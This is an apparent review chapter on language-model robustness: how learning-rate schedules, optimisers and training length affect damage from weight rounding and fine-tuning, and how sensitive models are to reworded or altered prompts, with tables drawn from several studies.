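The effect of the amount of training text is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. Many developers use a *cosine schedule*, which lowers the rate gradually from near the start of training to the end, so a later checkpoint has been trained on more text and at a lower rate. A *warmup-stable-decay schedule* keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only in a final phase, the cooldown.

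Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. During this phase, its relative error after rounding to 4 bits rose quickly, then stayed nearly level. When the learning rate fell, the error rose sharply to well above any earlier value, while the loss before rounding improved.

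According to Kumar and colleagues' formula, the error should have more than tripled between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 had seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 900 in the experiments on which the formula is based.

In the OLMo2 models, the error rose slowly during a cosine schedule and then steeply during a short final decay. The error was less regular in two families. Apertus's was large and erratic from the beginning, and Amber's jumped after a brief disturbance in training, but both still increased as the learning rate fell.

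Public models don't isolate the effect of lowering the learning rate, because developers often change other things at the same time. OLMo2, for example, switched to higher-quality text for its final phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a model with 160 million parameters on a single dataset at a constant learning rate, and lowered the rate in separate cooldowns after various amounts of text between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The error from rounding rose slightly during the constant phase and sharply in every cooldown, but the finished models all had similar errors. Kumar and colleagues' formula would have predicted an almost threefold difference between the shortest and longest runs.

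They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With a cosine schedule, the error again grew noticeably with the number of tokens. With a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, the error grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one, and the loss before rounding could also be lower. Kumar and colleagues had tried a second schedule on their smallest model and found that the error still grew. But that schedule lowered the learning rate linearly after a short warmup, so the test could not separate the effect of more text from the effect of decay either.

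Curvature is a plausible link between the learning rate and the error from rounding. At the edge of stability, sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so lowering η allows sharpness to rise. In the model with 160 million parameters, only the largest eigenvalue rose noticeably during the constant phase, and the trace of the Hessian stayed fairly stable. During the cooldown, all 25 of the largest eigenvalues rose and the trace jumped, closely following the quantization error. Rofin and colleagues reported a similar finding for language models after adding random noise to the weights of checkpoints from five public models.

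The gradient also grows near the end of training, but this growth does not seem to cause the quantization error, since a modified optimiser that reduced the growth left the error almost unchanged. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues still treat the curvature explanation as a hypothesis, because the causes of curvature are poorly understood in such complex training.

### Higher learning rates and weight averaging

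Among models with 160 million parameters that differed only in their highest learning rate, those trained at higher rates consistently had smaller quantization errors. Models trained at 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before rounding, but the model trained at 0.003 was better afterwards. Rounding moved the weights further in models trained at higher rates, but the lower curvature of the loss around those weights more than made up for the larger perturbation.

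OLMo2-7B, trained on 250 billion tokens followed by a 50-billion-token cooldown, showed the same pattern with smaller errors. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error among models with similar losses, though by less than a higher learning rate did.

*Weight averaging* can partly replace the cooldown. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a low region of the loss. Lowering the rate lets them settle, while averaging several recent checkpoints cancels much of the movement. If the loss were exactly quadratic, its curvature would be the same everywhere, so averaging would lower the loss but leave the quantization error unchanged. The loss of a real network has flatter and sharper regions. The high learning rate keeps the checkpoints in a flatter region, and their average can stay there, whereas a cooldown may lead into a sharper one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' measurements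 of curvature agree with this account.

Each averaged model combined five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, from the run with 160 million parameters. Before rounding, the averaged models were better than the individual checkpoints but worse than models that had gone through a cooldown. After rounding to 3 bits, the averaged models had a lower loss than any of the cooldown models.

Averaging also helped in larger models. OLMo2's developers averaged the weights of several models that had trained on different data in the final phase, and the result had a smaller quantization error than any of them. The released version of SmolLM3 mixes two checkpoints in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, and it lost less from rounding than either. Neither mixture was designed to resist rounding, so this benefit required nothing extra.

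Rounding a model's weights during training can also prepare it for later rounding. Kumar and colleagues found that later rounding does less harm to models trained at lower precision, because training has already adapted them to similar errors. The tradeoff, as is usual with robustness, is that these models have a higher loss before any further rounding, as if they had fewer parameters.

### Is there a trade-off between fit and rounding error?

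During the cooldown, the loss before rounding falls but the quantization error rises. Both contribute to the rounded model's loss, so the cooldown helps only if the loss before rounding falls by more than the quantization error rises, which depends on the number of bits. The 3-bit results with averaging suggest that a full cooldown is no longer the best choice when rounding is coarse.

However, some changes to training improve both the loss and the quantization error, or improve one without worsening the other, so the trade-off is not fixed. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced the quantization error at a similar loss. In OLMo-1B, an average of the released checkpoints was better than the final model both before and after rounding. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher starting rate also gave a lower loss and a smaller 4-bit error than a constant rate with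 a cooldown. A developer who observed only one training run would see sensitivity rise as the fit improved, and could wrongly conclude that a better fit always makes a model more fragile.

The 2024 formulas probably still describe small models trained with cosine schedules. The dispute over schedules also doesn't affect the finding that larger models lose less from rounding. The forecast for 100 trillion tokens is much less reliable, because it assumes that the error grows with the amount of text, when that growth depends heavily on the learning rate. But the amount of text may still matter. In the model with 70 million parameters, the error continued to grow even at a constant learning rate. SmolLM3's error stayed level for a long stretch, but this was before its only cooldown, so it doesn't show how large the error would have been if the cooldown had started after, say, 1 trillion tokens.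 The experiments that varied the start of the cooldown used small models.

### Comparisons of optimisers

The update rule may also affect the curvature of the final model. Most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Muon, a newer alternative, updates each weight matrix as a whole, with equal strength in all directions. Shampoo uses an estimate of curvature.

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers. At each size, they compared checkpoints with the same loss and rounded each layer's weights and inputs to 4 bits. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks after rounding for the three optimisers they used at every size.

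| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.7% |
| 500 million | 55.2% | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| 760 million | 59.2% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 62.5% | 47.8% | 63.9% |

Muon gave the best accuracy before rounding when each optimiser trained for the full length, at 69.2% for the largest model, but it was the worst of the three after rounding. Shampoo's advantage over AdamW is small at most sizes. A few unusually large values in a layer's inputs, the usual warning sign, did not predict the damage from rounding. Shampoo's models had the most extreme values but lost the least accuracy. Vlassis and colleagues attribute this to errors building up from layer to layer, which a measurement at a single layer misses.

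*Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, October 2026) compared fifteen optimisers and reached a more favourable conclusion about Muon. It continued training two small models with each optimiser, then rounded only the weights to 4 bits. Some of the optimisers use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). FP-SOMA combines Muon with a version of SAM that needs two gradient calculations per step, and SOMA needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient. These are the results for Pythia-70M (lower perplexity is better).

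| Optimiser | Perplexity before rounding | After rounding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| SOMA | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55% |
| FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% |
| AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% |
| AdamW with SAM | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% |
| SGD | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56% |

The choice of basic optimiser matters much more than adding SAM, which lowers perplexity after rounding by about 0.5% with Muon, 1.2% with AdamW and not at all with SGD. On the other model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, rounding raised perplexity by 3.98% with Muon and 3.42% with FP-SOMA. The increase was smaller with FP-SOMA only because its perplexity before rounding was slightly worse. After rounding, the perplexities were 23.87 and 23.86 respectively.

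The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both used small models, and at 125 million parameters Vlassis and colleagues found no difference between Muon and AdamW either. Muon's weakness appeared only in Vlassis and colleagues' larger models, and it may also have come from rounding the inputs, which Geetika and colleagues did not round.

The gains from SAM may also be small because the additional training was short. All fifteen optimisers started from the same released weights and ran for only about 400 million tokens. Watts and colleagues applied SAM for 50 billion tokens to OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. The drop in benchmark performance from 4-bit rounding was then 40% smaller than after the same training with AdamW.

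## Language models fine-tuned after long pretraining

*Pretraining* a language model on a huge amount of general text produces a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* then continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Like rounding, fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can damage abilities the model acquired earlier, which is called *forgetting*. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to such changes, it could improve the base model but make the fine-tuned model worse.

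This matters most for small models, which developers often pretrain for a very long time because they are cheap to run and keep improving with more text. A 2022 estimate of the most compute-efficient amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### OLMo-1B before and after fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The earliest had trained on 40 billion tokens and the last on about 3 trillion. They instruction-tuned each checkpoint on the 180,000 preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant. They tried seven learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, in which a larger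 language model compares the tuned model's answers with those of a reference model.

The base model improved on every benchmark throughout pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and lower on tests of everyday physical reasoning and sentence completion. Overall, it was no better than a fine-tuned checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

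Springer and colleagues use *progressive sensitivity* to mean that a change of fixed size does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained, and *catastrophic overtraining* to mean that longer pretraining leaves the model worse after the change. Suppose longer pretraining raises a base score from 60 to 61. If the damage from fine-tuning grows from 2 points to 2.5, the final score still rises, from 58 to 58.5. If the damage grows to 4 points, the final score falls to 57. Both cases show progressive sensitivity, but only the second shows catastrophic overtraining.

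The result also depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining. But the fine-tuned models' scores on the physical reasoning test fell, and the gap between the base and fine-tuned models widened on several other text benchmarks.

These experiments can't show how general the effect is. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with around 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may have been less overtrained rather than more resistant. The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from a single pretraining run, with none between about 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens, so it is uncertain when performance begins to fall. Most importantly, the learning rate decreased during that run, so the later checkpoints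 differed from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the amount of text.

### Controlled runs with noise and fine-tuning

To remove the difference in final learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, with a separate run for each amount of text. In every run, the learning rate rose to a peak of 0.0003 and then fell to zero on a cosine schedule. The main results are for the 30-million-parameter model, which was trained on over 4,000 tokens per parameter in its longest run.

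The researchers first added random Gaussian noise to the weights. The noise in each layer was proportional to the typical size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so it was equally large for every run. They then measured perplexity on web text the model had not seen. At any noise level, perplexity rose more after longer pretraining.

The perplexity of the noisy model first fell and then rose as the amount of pretraining text increased. It fell while the base model improved faster than the damage from noise grew, and rose once the damage grew faster. With stronger noise, the turning point came after fewer tokens.

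Fine-tuning gave a similar pattern to random noise, although it moves the weights in chosen directions. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics, computer code and text classification, with learning rates from 0.000004 to 0.006. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fixing the learning rate is a reasonable counterpart to fixing the size of the noise, because the distance fine-tuning moved the weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and depended little on the amount of pretraining.

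In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best on the new task. When Springer and colleagues did this for each model, the results varied between datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Does long pretraining eventually harm the new task? | Does it eventually harm prediction of web text? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | no | yes |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| MR (film reviews) | no | yes |
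| RTE (whether one text implies another) | yes | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | yes | no |
| SIQA (social situations) | no | no |

A model with longer pretraining may need a smaller learning rate in fine-tuning to get the best result on the new task. If the best learning rate shrinks fast enough as pretraining lengthens, the smaller change to the weights offsets the greater sensitivity. If it shrinks slowly or not at all, the model eventually gets worse at predicting web text, and sometimes at the new task too. A developer can limit forgetting by choosing a learning rate below the best one, but the model then learns less from fine-tuning.

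### Weak features in a linear network

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a two-layer network simple enough to analyse exactly. The layers, W₁ and W₂, are d × d matrices, and pretraining adjusts them so that their product matches a target matrix A. The loss is ‖W₁W₂ − A‖², the sum of the squared errors over all entries.

The target consists of separate patterns, called features, with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … (the singular values of A). Earlier work showed that when training starts from very small weights and takes very small steps, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first. Each unlearned feature of strength σ adds σ² to the loss. To represent a feature, each layer contributes a factor of √σ, so after the network has learned n features, the squared entries of each layer add up to σ₁ + … + σₙ.

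Now add independent noise Z₁ and Z₂ to the two layers, with variance γ² in every entry. The error becomes

(W₁W₂ − A) + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂.

Because the noise is independent and averages zero, the products of different terms cancel on average. The expected loss is therefore the sum of the four expected squares:

(sum of σᵢ² over unlearned features) + 2dγ² · (sum of σᵢ over learned features) + d³γ⁴.

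The middle term comes from Z₁W₂ and W₁Z₂, each of which contributes dγ² times the sum of the learned strengths. The last term doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Learning one more feature of strength σ removes σ² from the first term and adds 2dγ²σ to the second, so it changes the expected loss by

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

The benefit of learning a feature grows with the square of its strength, while the harm under noise grows only in proportion to its strength. A feature is therefore worth learning only if its strength σ exceeds 2dγ².

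For example, let d = 10 and γ² = 0.05, so the dividing line is 1. The target has five features with strengths 4, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Latest feature learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.98 | 2.50 | 25.48 | |
| 4 | 6.98 | 6.50 | 13.48 | −12.00 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 8.50 | 11.48 | −2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 10.00 | 10.73 | −0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 10.80 | 10.89 | +0.16 |
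| 0.3 | 0 | 11.10 | 11.10 | +0.21 |

Without noise, the loss falls at every stage. With noise, it is lowest after three features, and learning the last two raises it. If γ² is 0.02, the dividing line falls to 0.4 and only learning the weakest feature raises the loss. If γ² is 0.01, the line falls to 0.2 and the network should learn all five. The controlled runs likewise reached their turning point later when the noise was weaker.

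This growing sensitivity shows up in the trace of the Hessian, which determines the average damage from weak random noise, but not in the largest eigenvalue. Once the first feature is learned, the largest eigenvalue stays at 4σ₁, or 16, while the trace rises from 160 to 344 as the network learns the remaining features. The weak features do little harm in this example. Learning the last two raises the noisy loss by 0.37, whereas learning the first three lowers it by 14.75.

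The theory of fine-tuning uses the same network. The new task has the same features with different strengths, and fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its pretraining strength σ to its new strength τ. Unlearned features stay at zero. After fine-tuning, a learned feature therefore adds (τ − σ)² to the pretraining loss, compared with σ² if the network had never learned it. Learning the feature makes this loss higher only if τ is more than twice σ. For example, if σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, the feature adds 0.25 if learned and 0.09 if not.

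Springer and colleagues conclude that overtraining is inevitable when the two tasks differ enough in this way and nothing limits fine-tuning. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays overtraining. With a penalty as strong as the fine-tuning loss, the feature in the example stops halfway, at 0.55. It then adds only 0.0625 to the pretraining loss, but it now adds the same amount to the loss on the new task.

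However, the condition is hard to meet. If fine-tuning erases a feature completely (τ = 0), the network is exactly as good at the pretraining task as if it had never learned the feature. In this model, forgetting alone can therefore cancel the benefit of longer pretraining but can't make the result worse. Longer pretraining makes the result worse only when the new task needs a feature much more strongly than pretraining did, and it is unclear whether this resembles instruction tuning in real language models.

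### The size of the fine-tuning steps

The learning rate during fine-tuning affects how much a model forgets, even when the final fit is equally good. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, using a range of constant learning rates. When two runs of the same model reached the same training loss, the run with the higher learning rate had usually lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks.

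They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. For each layer, they found the main directions in which activity varied and measured the average angle between the old and new directions. At equal training loss, larger steps had rotated these directions further from the base model's.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at a single step. The rotation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the fall in loss does not, because the loss curves upwards. If the loss initially falls at a rate of 1 along the step and has a curvature of κ, a step of length a lowers it by a − ½κa².

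| Step length a | Curvature κ | Fall in loss | Distance moved per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

Tripling either the step length or the curvature doubles the distance that the weights travel for each unit of improvement. In general, this distance per unit of improvement is 1/(1 − ½κa), so only the product of the curvature κ and the step length a matters. This agrees with a second experiment, in which Rofin and colleagues kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from later, sharper checkpoints. The loss and the rotation changed much as they did with a higher learning rate.

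They argue that larger changes to the model can't alone explain the difference between learning rates, because all the runs reached the same training loss. But the table shows that two runs can reach the same loss after moving different distances, so a longer path through the weights could be part of the explanation.

They advise using the smallest learning rate for fine-tuning that does not reduce performance on the new task. Jiacheng Lin and colleagues also found in 2026 that smaller learning rates give a better balance between learning and forgetting. But Rofin and colleagues compared runs by loss on the fine-tuning examples, so their results don't show how small the learning rate can be before performance on new instructions suffers.

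### Does learning-rate decay explain the controlled runs?

Lower learning rates have the opposite effect in pretraining. They allow sharpness to rise, which the rounding experiments linked to greater damage. Rofin and colleagues propose that catastrophic overtraining comes from learning-rate decay during pretraining, not from the amount of text alone.

Their best evidence again comes from SmolLM3, because its learning rate stayed constant for much of pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout pretraining for 500 steps each. Fine-tuning rotated the directions of internal activity by about the same amount for every checkpoint from the constant phase. Both the rotation and the loss of accuracy increased sharply as soon as the pretraining learning rate began to fall. If the amount of text were the main cause, some of this increase should have appeared earlier, because the model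 had already seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter when the rate began to fall.

The same explanation fits the OLMo-1B checkpoints, whose learning rate fell as the amount of text grew, but a direct test did not support it. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in the two runs and, if anything, decreased slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different training dataset disturbed it, and they acknowledge that their evidence for a causal link is only correlational.

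The final learning rate can't account for the difference in sensitivity between models in the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues. All of the runs ended at a learning rate of zero after the same peak, yet the models trained on more text were still more sensitive.

The length of the learning-rate decay might explain why longer runs produce sharper models. A cosine schedule stretches with the run, so a model that trains for longer also spends more steps at low rates. In these runs, the rate was below about 3% of its peak for the last tenth of training, which was roughly 1,500 steps in the shortest run and 49,000 in the longest. Sharpness takes time to rise after the rate falls, and the longer runs allowed more time for this.

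Watts and colleagues found support for this when they varied only the length of the learning-rate decay. They trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant until a final decay. The base model was best when the decay took 20% of training, but the balance between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning was best at 5%, the shortest decay they tried.

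However, the linear network becomes more sensitive even without learning-rate decay, because it learns more features. In real models, learning more from the text may also raise sensitivity, especially when the model is small for the amount of text. In the rounding experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, more text increased the error in the smallest model even without a cosine schedule.

The clearest test would be to pretrain models on different amounts of text at a constant learning rate, decay the rate over the same number of steps for each, and then fine-tune them. None of these three fine-tuning studies did this. For now, learning-rate decay is the better explanation for SmolLM3, but the controlled runs don't rule out an additional effect of the amount of text.

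### Pretraining for flatter minima

If the damage comes from sensitivity to changes in the weights, reducing that sensitivity during pretraining could help. Watts and colleagues tested this by comparing sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with AdamW in models with 20 to 150 million parameters.

To allow for different fine-tuning rates, they fine-tuned each base model many times and recorded each result's loss on the new task and on general text. They could then find the smallest increase in general-text loss needed to reach a given performance on the new task. When the 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens with AdamW, fine-tuning it on computer code raised its loss on general text by about 0.5. With SAM, the increase was 0.1 for the same performance on code.

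SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. To check whether this was only because SAM learns more slowly, and so behaves like a shorter run with AdamW, Watts and colleagues also compared base models with equal pretraining losses. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, the AdamW models began to get worse after fine-tuning once their base loss had fallen to around 3.43, but the SAM models did not.

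These runs do not fully separate the effect of more text from that of the learning rate. Because Watts and colleagues chose the best peak learning rate for each amount of text, the peak fell from 0.001 for the shortest 60-million-parameter run to 0.0003 for the longest. In their separate test at 192 billion tokens, a higher peak rate reduced forgetting, even when it made the base model worse. Part of the growing sensitivity may therefore come from the lower peaks. The runs by Springer and colleagues avoid this problem because they all had the same peak rate.

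Switching to SAM only for the final decay, a tenth of training, kept much of the benefit in the small models and added about 10% to the computation instead of doubling it. The OLMo-2-1B experiment in the previous section also used this approach, replacing AdamW with SAM for the last 50 billion tokens, while the learning rate was falling. This added about 1% to the total computation.

Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the AdamW and SAM versions on four datasets and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on ten benchmarks. With SAM, this drop was 31% smaller after fine-tuning on MetaMath (maths problems), 22% smaller on StackMathQA (maths questions and answers) and 35% smaller on Tülu-3 (instructions). In one passage they claim an improvement on all four datasets, but in the conclusion they state that SAM did not reduce forgetting on the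 fourth, MusicPile (music).

This robustness came with a small drop in the base model's average score, from 43.2 with AdamW to 42.9 with SAM. With only one training run for each optimiser, the difference could be due to chance.

The 40% smaller drop after 4-bit rounding, mentioned in the previous section, comes mostly from a single benchmark.

| | AdamW, before rounding | AdamW, 4 bits | SAM, before rounding | SAM, 4 bits |
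|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

GSM8K accounts for about 80% of the difference between the two rounded models. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM did better by only 0.4 points. Rounding may do so much more damage on GSM8K because its maths problems take many steps to solve, and one mistake can spoil the answer.

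### How well curvature predicts the damage

The argument for SAM assumes that damage from fine-tuning follows the same second-order formula, ½ δᵀHδ, as damage from rounding. Watts and colleagues checked this by measuring the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. The curvature rose with more pretraining, but more slowly with SAM than with AdamW, and it was lower in models trained with a higher peak learning rate. They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss in this direction, not by making fine-tuning move the weights less.

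However, the formula predicted the damage only approximately. It usually overestimated the loss, and the error grew with longer pretraining and larger fine-tuning steps. Springer and colleagues had found, by contrast, that the formula was accurate for very small changes to their models but greatly underestimated the loss from larger ones, whether random noise or fine-tuning. They therefore consider progressive sensitivity a broader effect than rising sharpness.

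The two studies used different models and fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. In either case, fine-tuning changes the weights so much that curvature at the starting point no longer determines the loss. Sharpness can indicate which of two similar models is likely to forget more, but it cannot replace fine-tuning and testing them.

### Evidence at larger scale

The later studies only partly replicate the result. Watts and colleagues again found that small models trained with AdamW became more sensitive when pretrained on more text, but three of the five authors had also worked on the original paper. Their experiment with OLMo-2-1B started from a single pretraining checkpoint, so it tests a remedy for forgetting but can't show whether longer pretraining had made the model worse.

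Rofin and colleagues, a separate team, confirmed that later checkpoints forget more. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy from the base model to the fine-tuned one. As in the example with scores of 60 and 61, this drop can grow even while the fine-tuned model improves with more pretraining, so a growing drop is evidence of progressive sensitivity but not necessarily of catastrophic overtraining.

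However, Springer and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Isik and colleagues fine-tuned language models for translation and saw no decline from long pretraining. Translation, like the questions about images, may be a task on which the decline doesn't occur.

If the number of tokens per parameter determines when the decline begins, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which OLMo-1B performed best. Llama-3-8B came fairly close to that ratio. But the ratio may not be what matters, since SmolLM3 passed it and its forgetting rose suddenly only after its learning rate fell.

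Most of this evidence concerns ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Watts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, training on human preferences, or adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a few added ones. Developers often use these methods after or instead of ordinary fine-tuning, and each changes the model differently, so the benefit of flatter pretraining may not carry over to them.

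## Language models given reworded or altered prompts

Rounding and fine-tuning change a language model's weights, whereas its users change only the *prompt*, the text they give it. They phrase the same question in different ways, misspell words, reformat lists and mention irrelevant details. The evidence on whether stronger models cope better with these changes varies with the kind of change and with how researchers score the answers.

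### Harmless changes and changes of meaning

Small changes can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but they almost never change what a photograph shows. A robust language model therefore has to keep its answer when a change to the prompt leaves the correct answer the same and revise it when the correct answer changes, so insensitivity to changes is not enough to make a model robust.

*Winograd schemas* test both abilities. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" means the son, but if "weak" replaces "heavy", it means the man. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) made seven kinds of harmless change to 285 such examples, such as changing the tense, making the people plural, swapping their names or putting the sentence in the passive voice. *Stability* is the share of altered examples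 for which the answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | 54.4% | 54.2% | 96.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on similar problems | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Humans | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

The word-association method picks the person or thing whose name occurs most often alongside the key words in ordinary text. Its answers are more stable than people's, but hardly more accurate than guessing. BERT, an early language model, changed its answer for almost a fifth of the altered examples, but lost only about 1 point of accuracy because its new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. The drop in accuracy alone therefore greatly understates its sensitivity.

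BERT's answers also tended not to change with the key word, which determines the right answer. Abdou and colleagues compared the examples on which BERT most strongly preferred the right answer with those on which it most strongly preferred the wrong one. More than half of the examples in the two groups came in matching pairs, in which BERT strongly preferred the same person whichever key word the sentence contained.

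### Early results on formats and maths problems

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering of prompts. They tried ten equivalent formats for each of 53 tasks and recorded the *spread*, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Llama-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats. Using larger models, adding more worked examples to the prompt and training models to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread.

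The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points with one format, their order reversed by at least 2 points with another format 14% of the time.

The spread is a worst-case measure, but a milder one than robust accuracy. It applies the same format to every question in a task, whereas robust accuracy allows a different perturbation for each example. The spread can't shrink as researchers try more formats, so the spread across ten formats is only a lower bound on the spread across all possible formats.

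Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school maths problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. New numbers, which change the correct answer but not the steps that lead to it, lowered accuracy more than new names did. Most of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on the new versions, perhaps because some had been trained on the originals. These differences were often small, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they are not statistically significant under a test that some critics consider more suitable.

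Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.5 |
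| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

Gemma 2B had the smallest drop in accuracy because it could solve few of the problems even without the clause. Among the capable models, accuracy without the clause does not predict the drop well. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, but its accuracy fell twice as much.

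Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. Another possible explanation is that school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a reader might reasonably assume that the clause matters. Comparing the models with students on the same problems would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the irrelevant-clause problems because nobody had released the original set. They traced the failures of Llama-3.3-70B to the stage at which the model selects which operations to perform. Strengthening a few of the components involved, without retraining, corrected 51% of the failures. So this model does form a plan, but the extra clause corrupts it. They tested only models from 2024, so their results don't show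 whether the newest models still make this mistake.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Sclar and colleagues mainly counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other listed options. Other tests require an exact string of characters. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would give the right answer in a different form, and a new prompt format can easily change that form.

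In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and asked another language model to judge whether each full answer was correct. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models.

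*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored several phrasings of each possible answer, and the gaps between models' English and Spanish results shrank, even for models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

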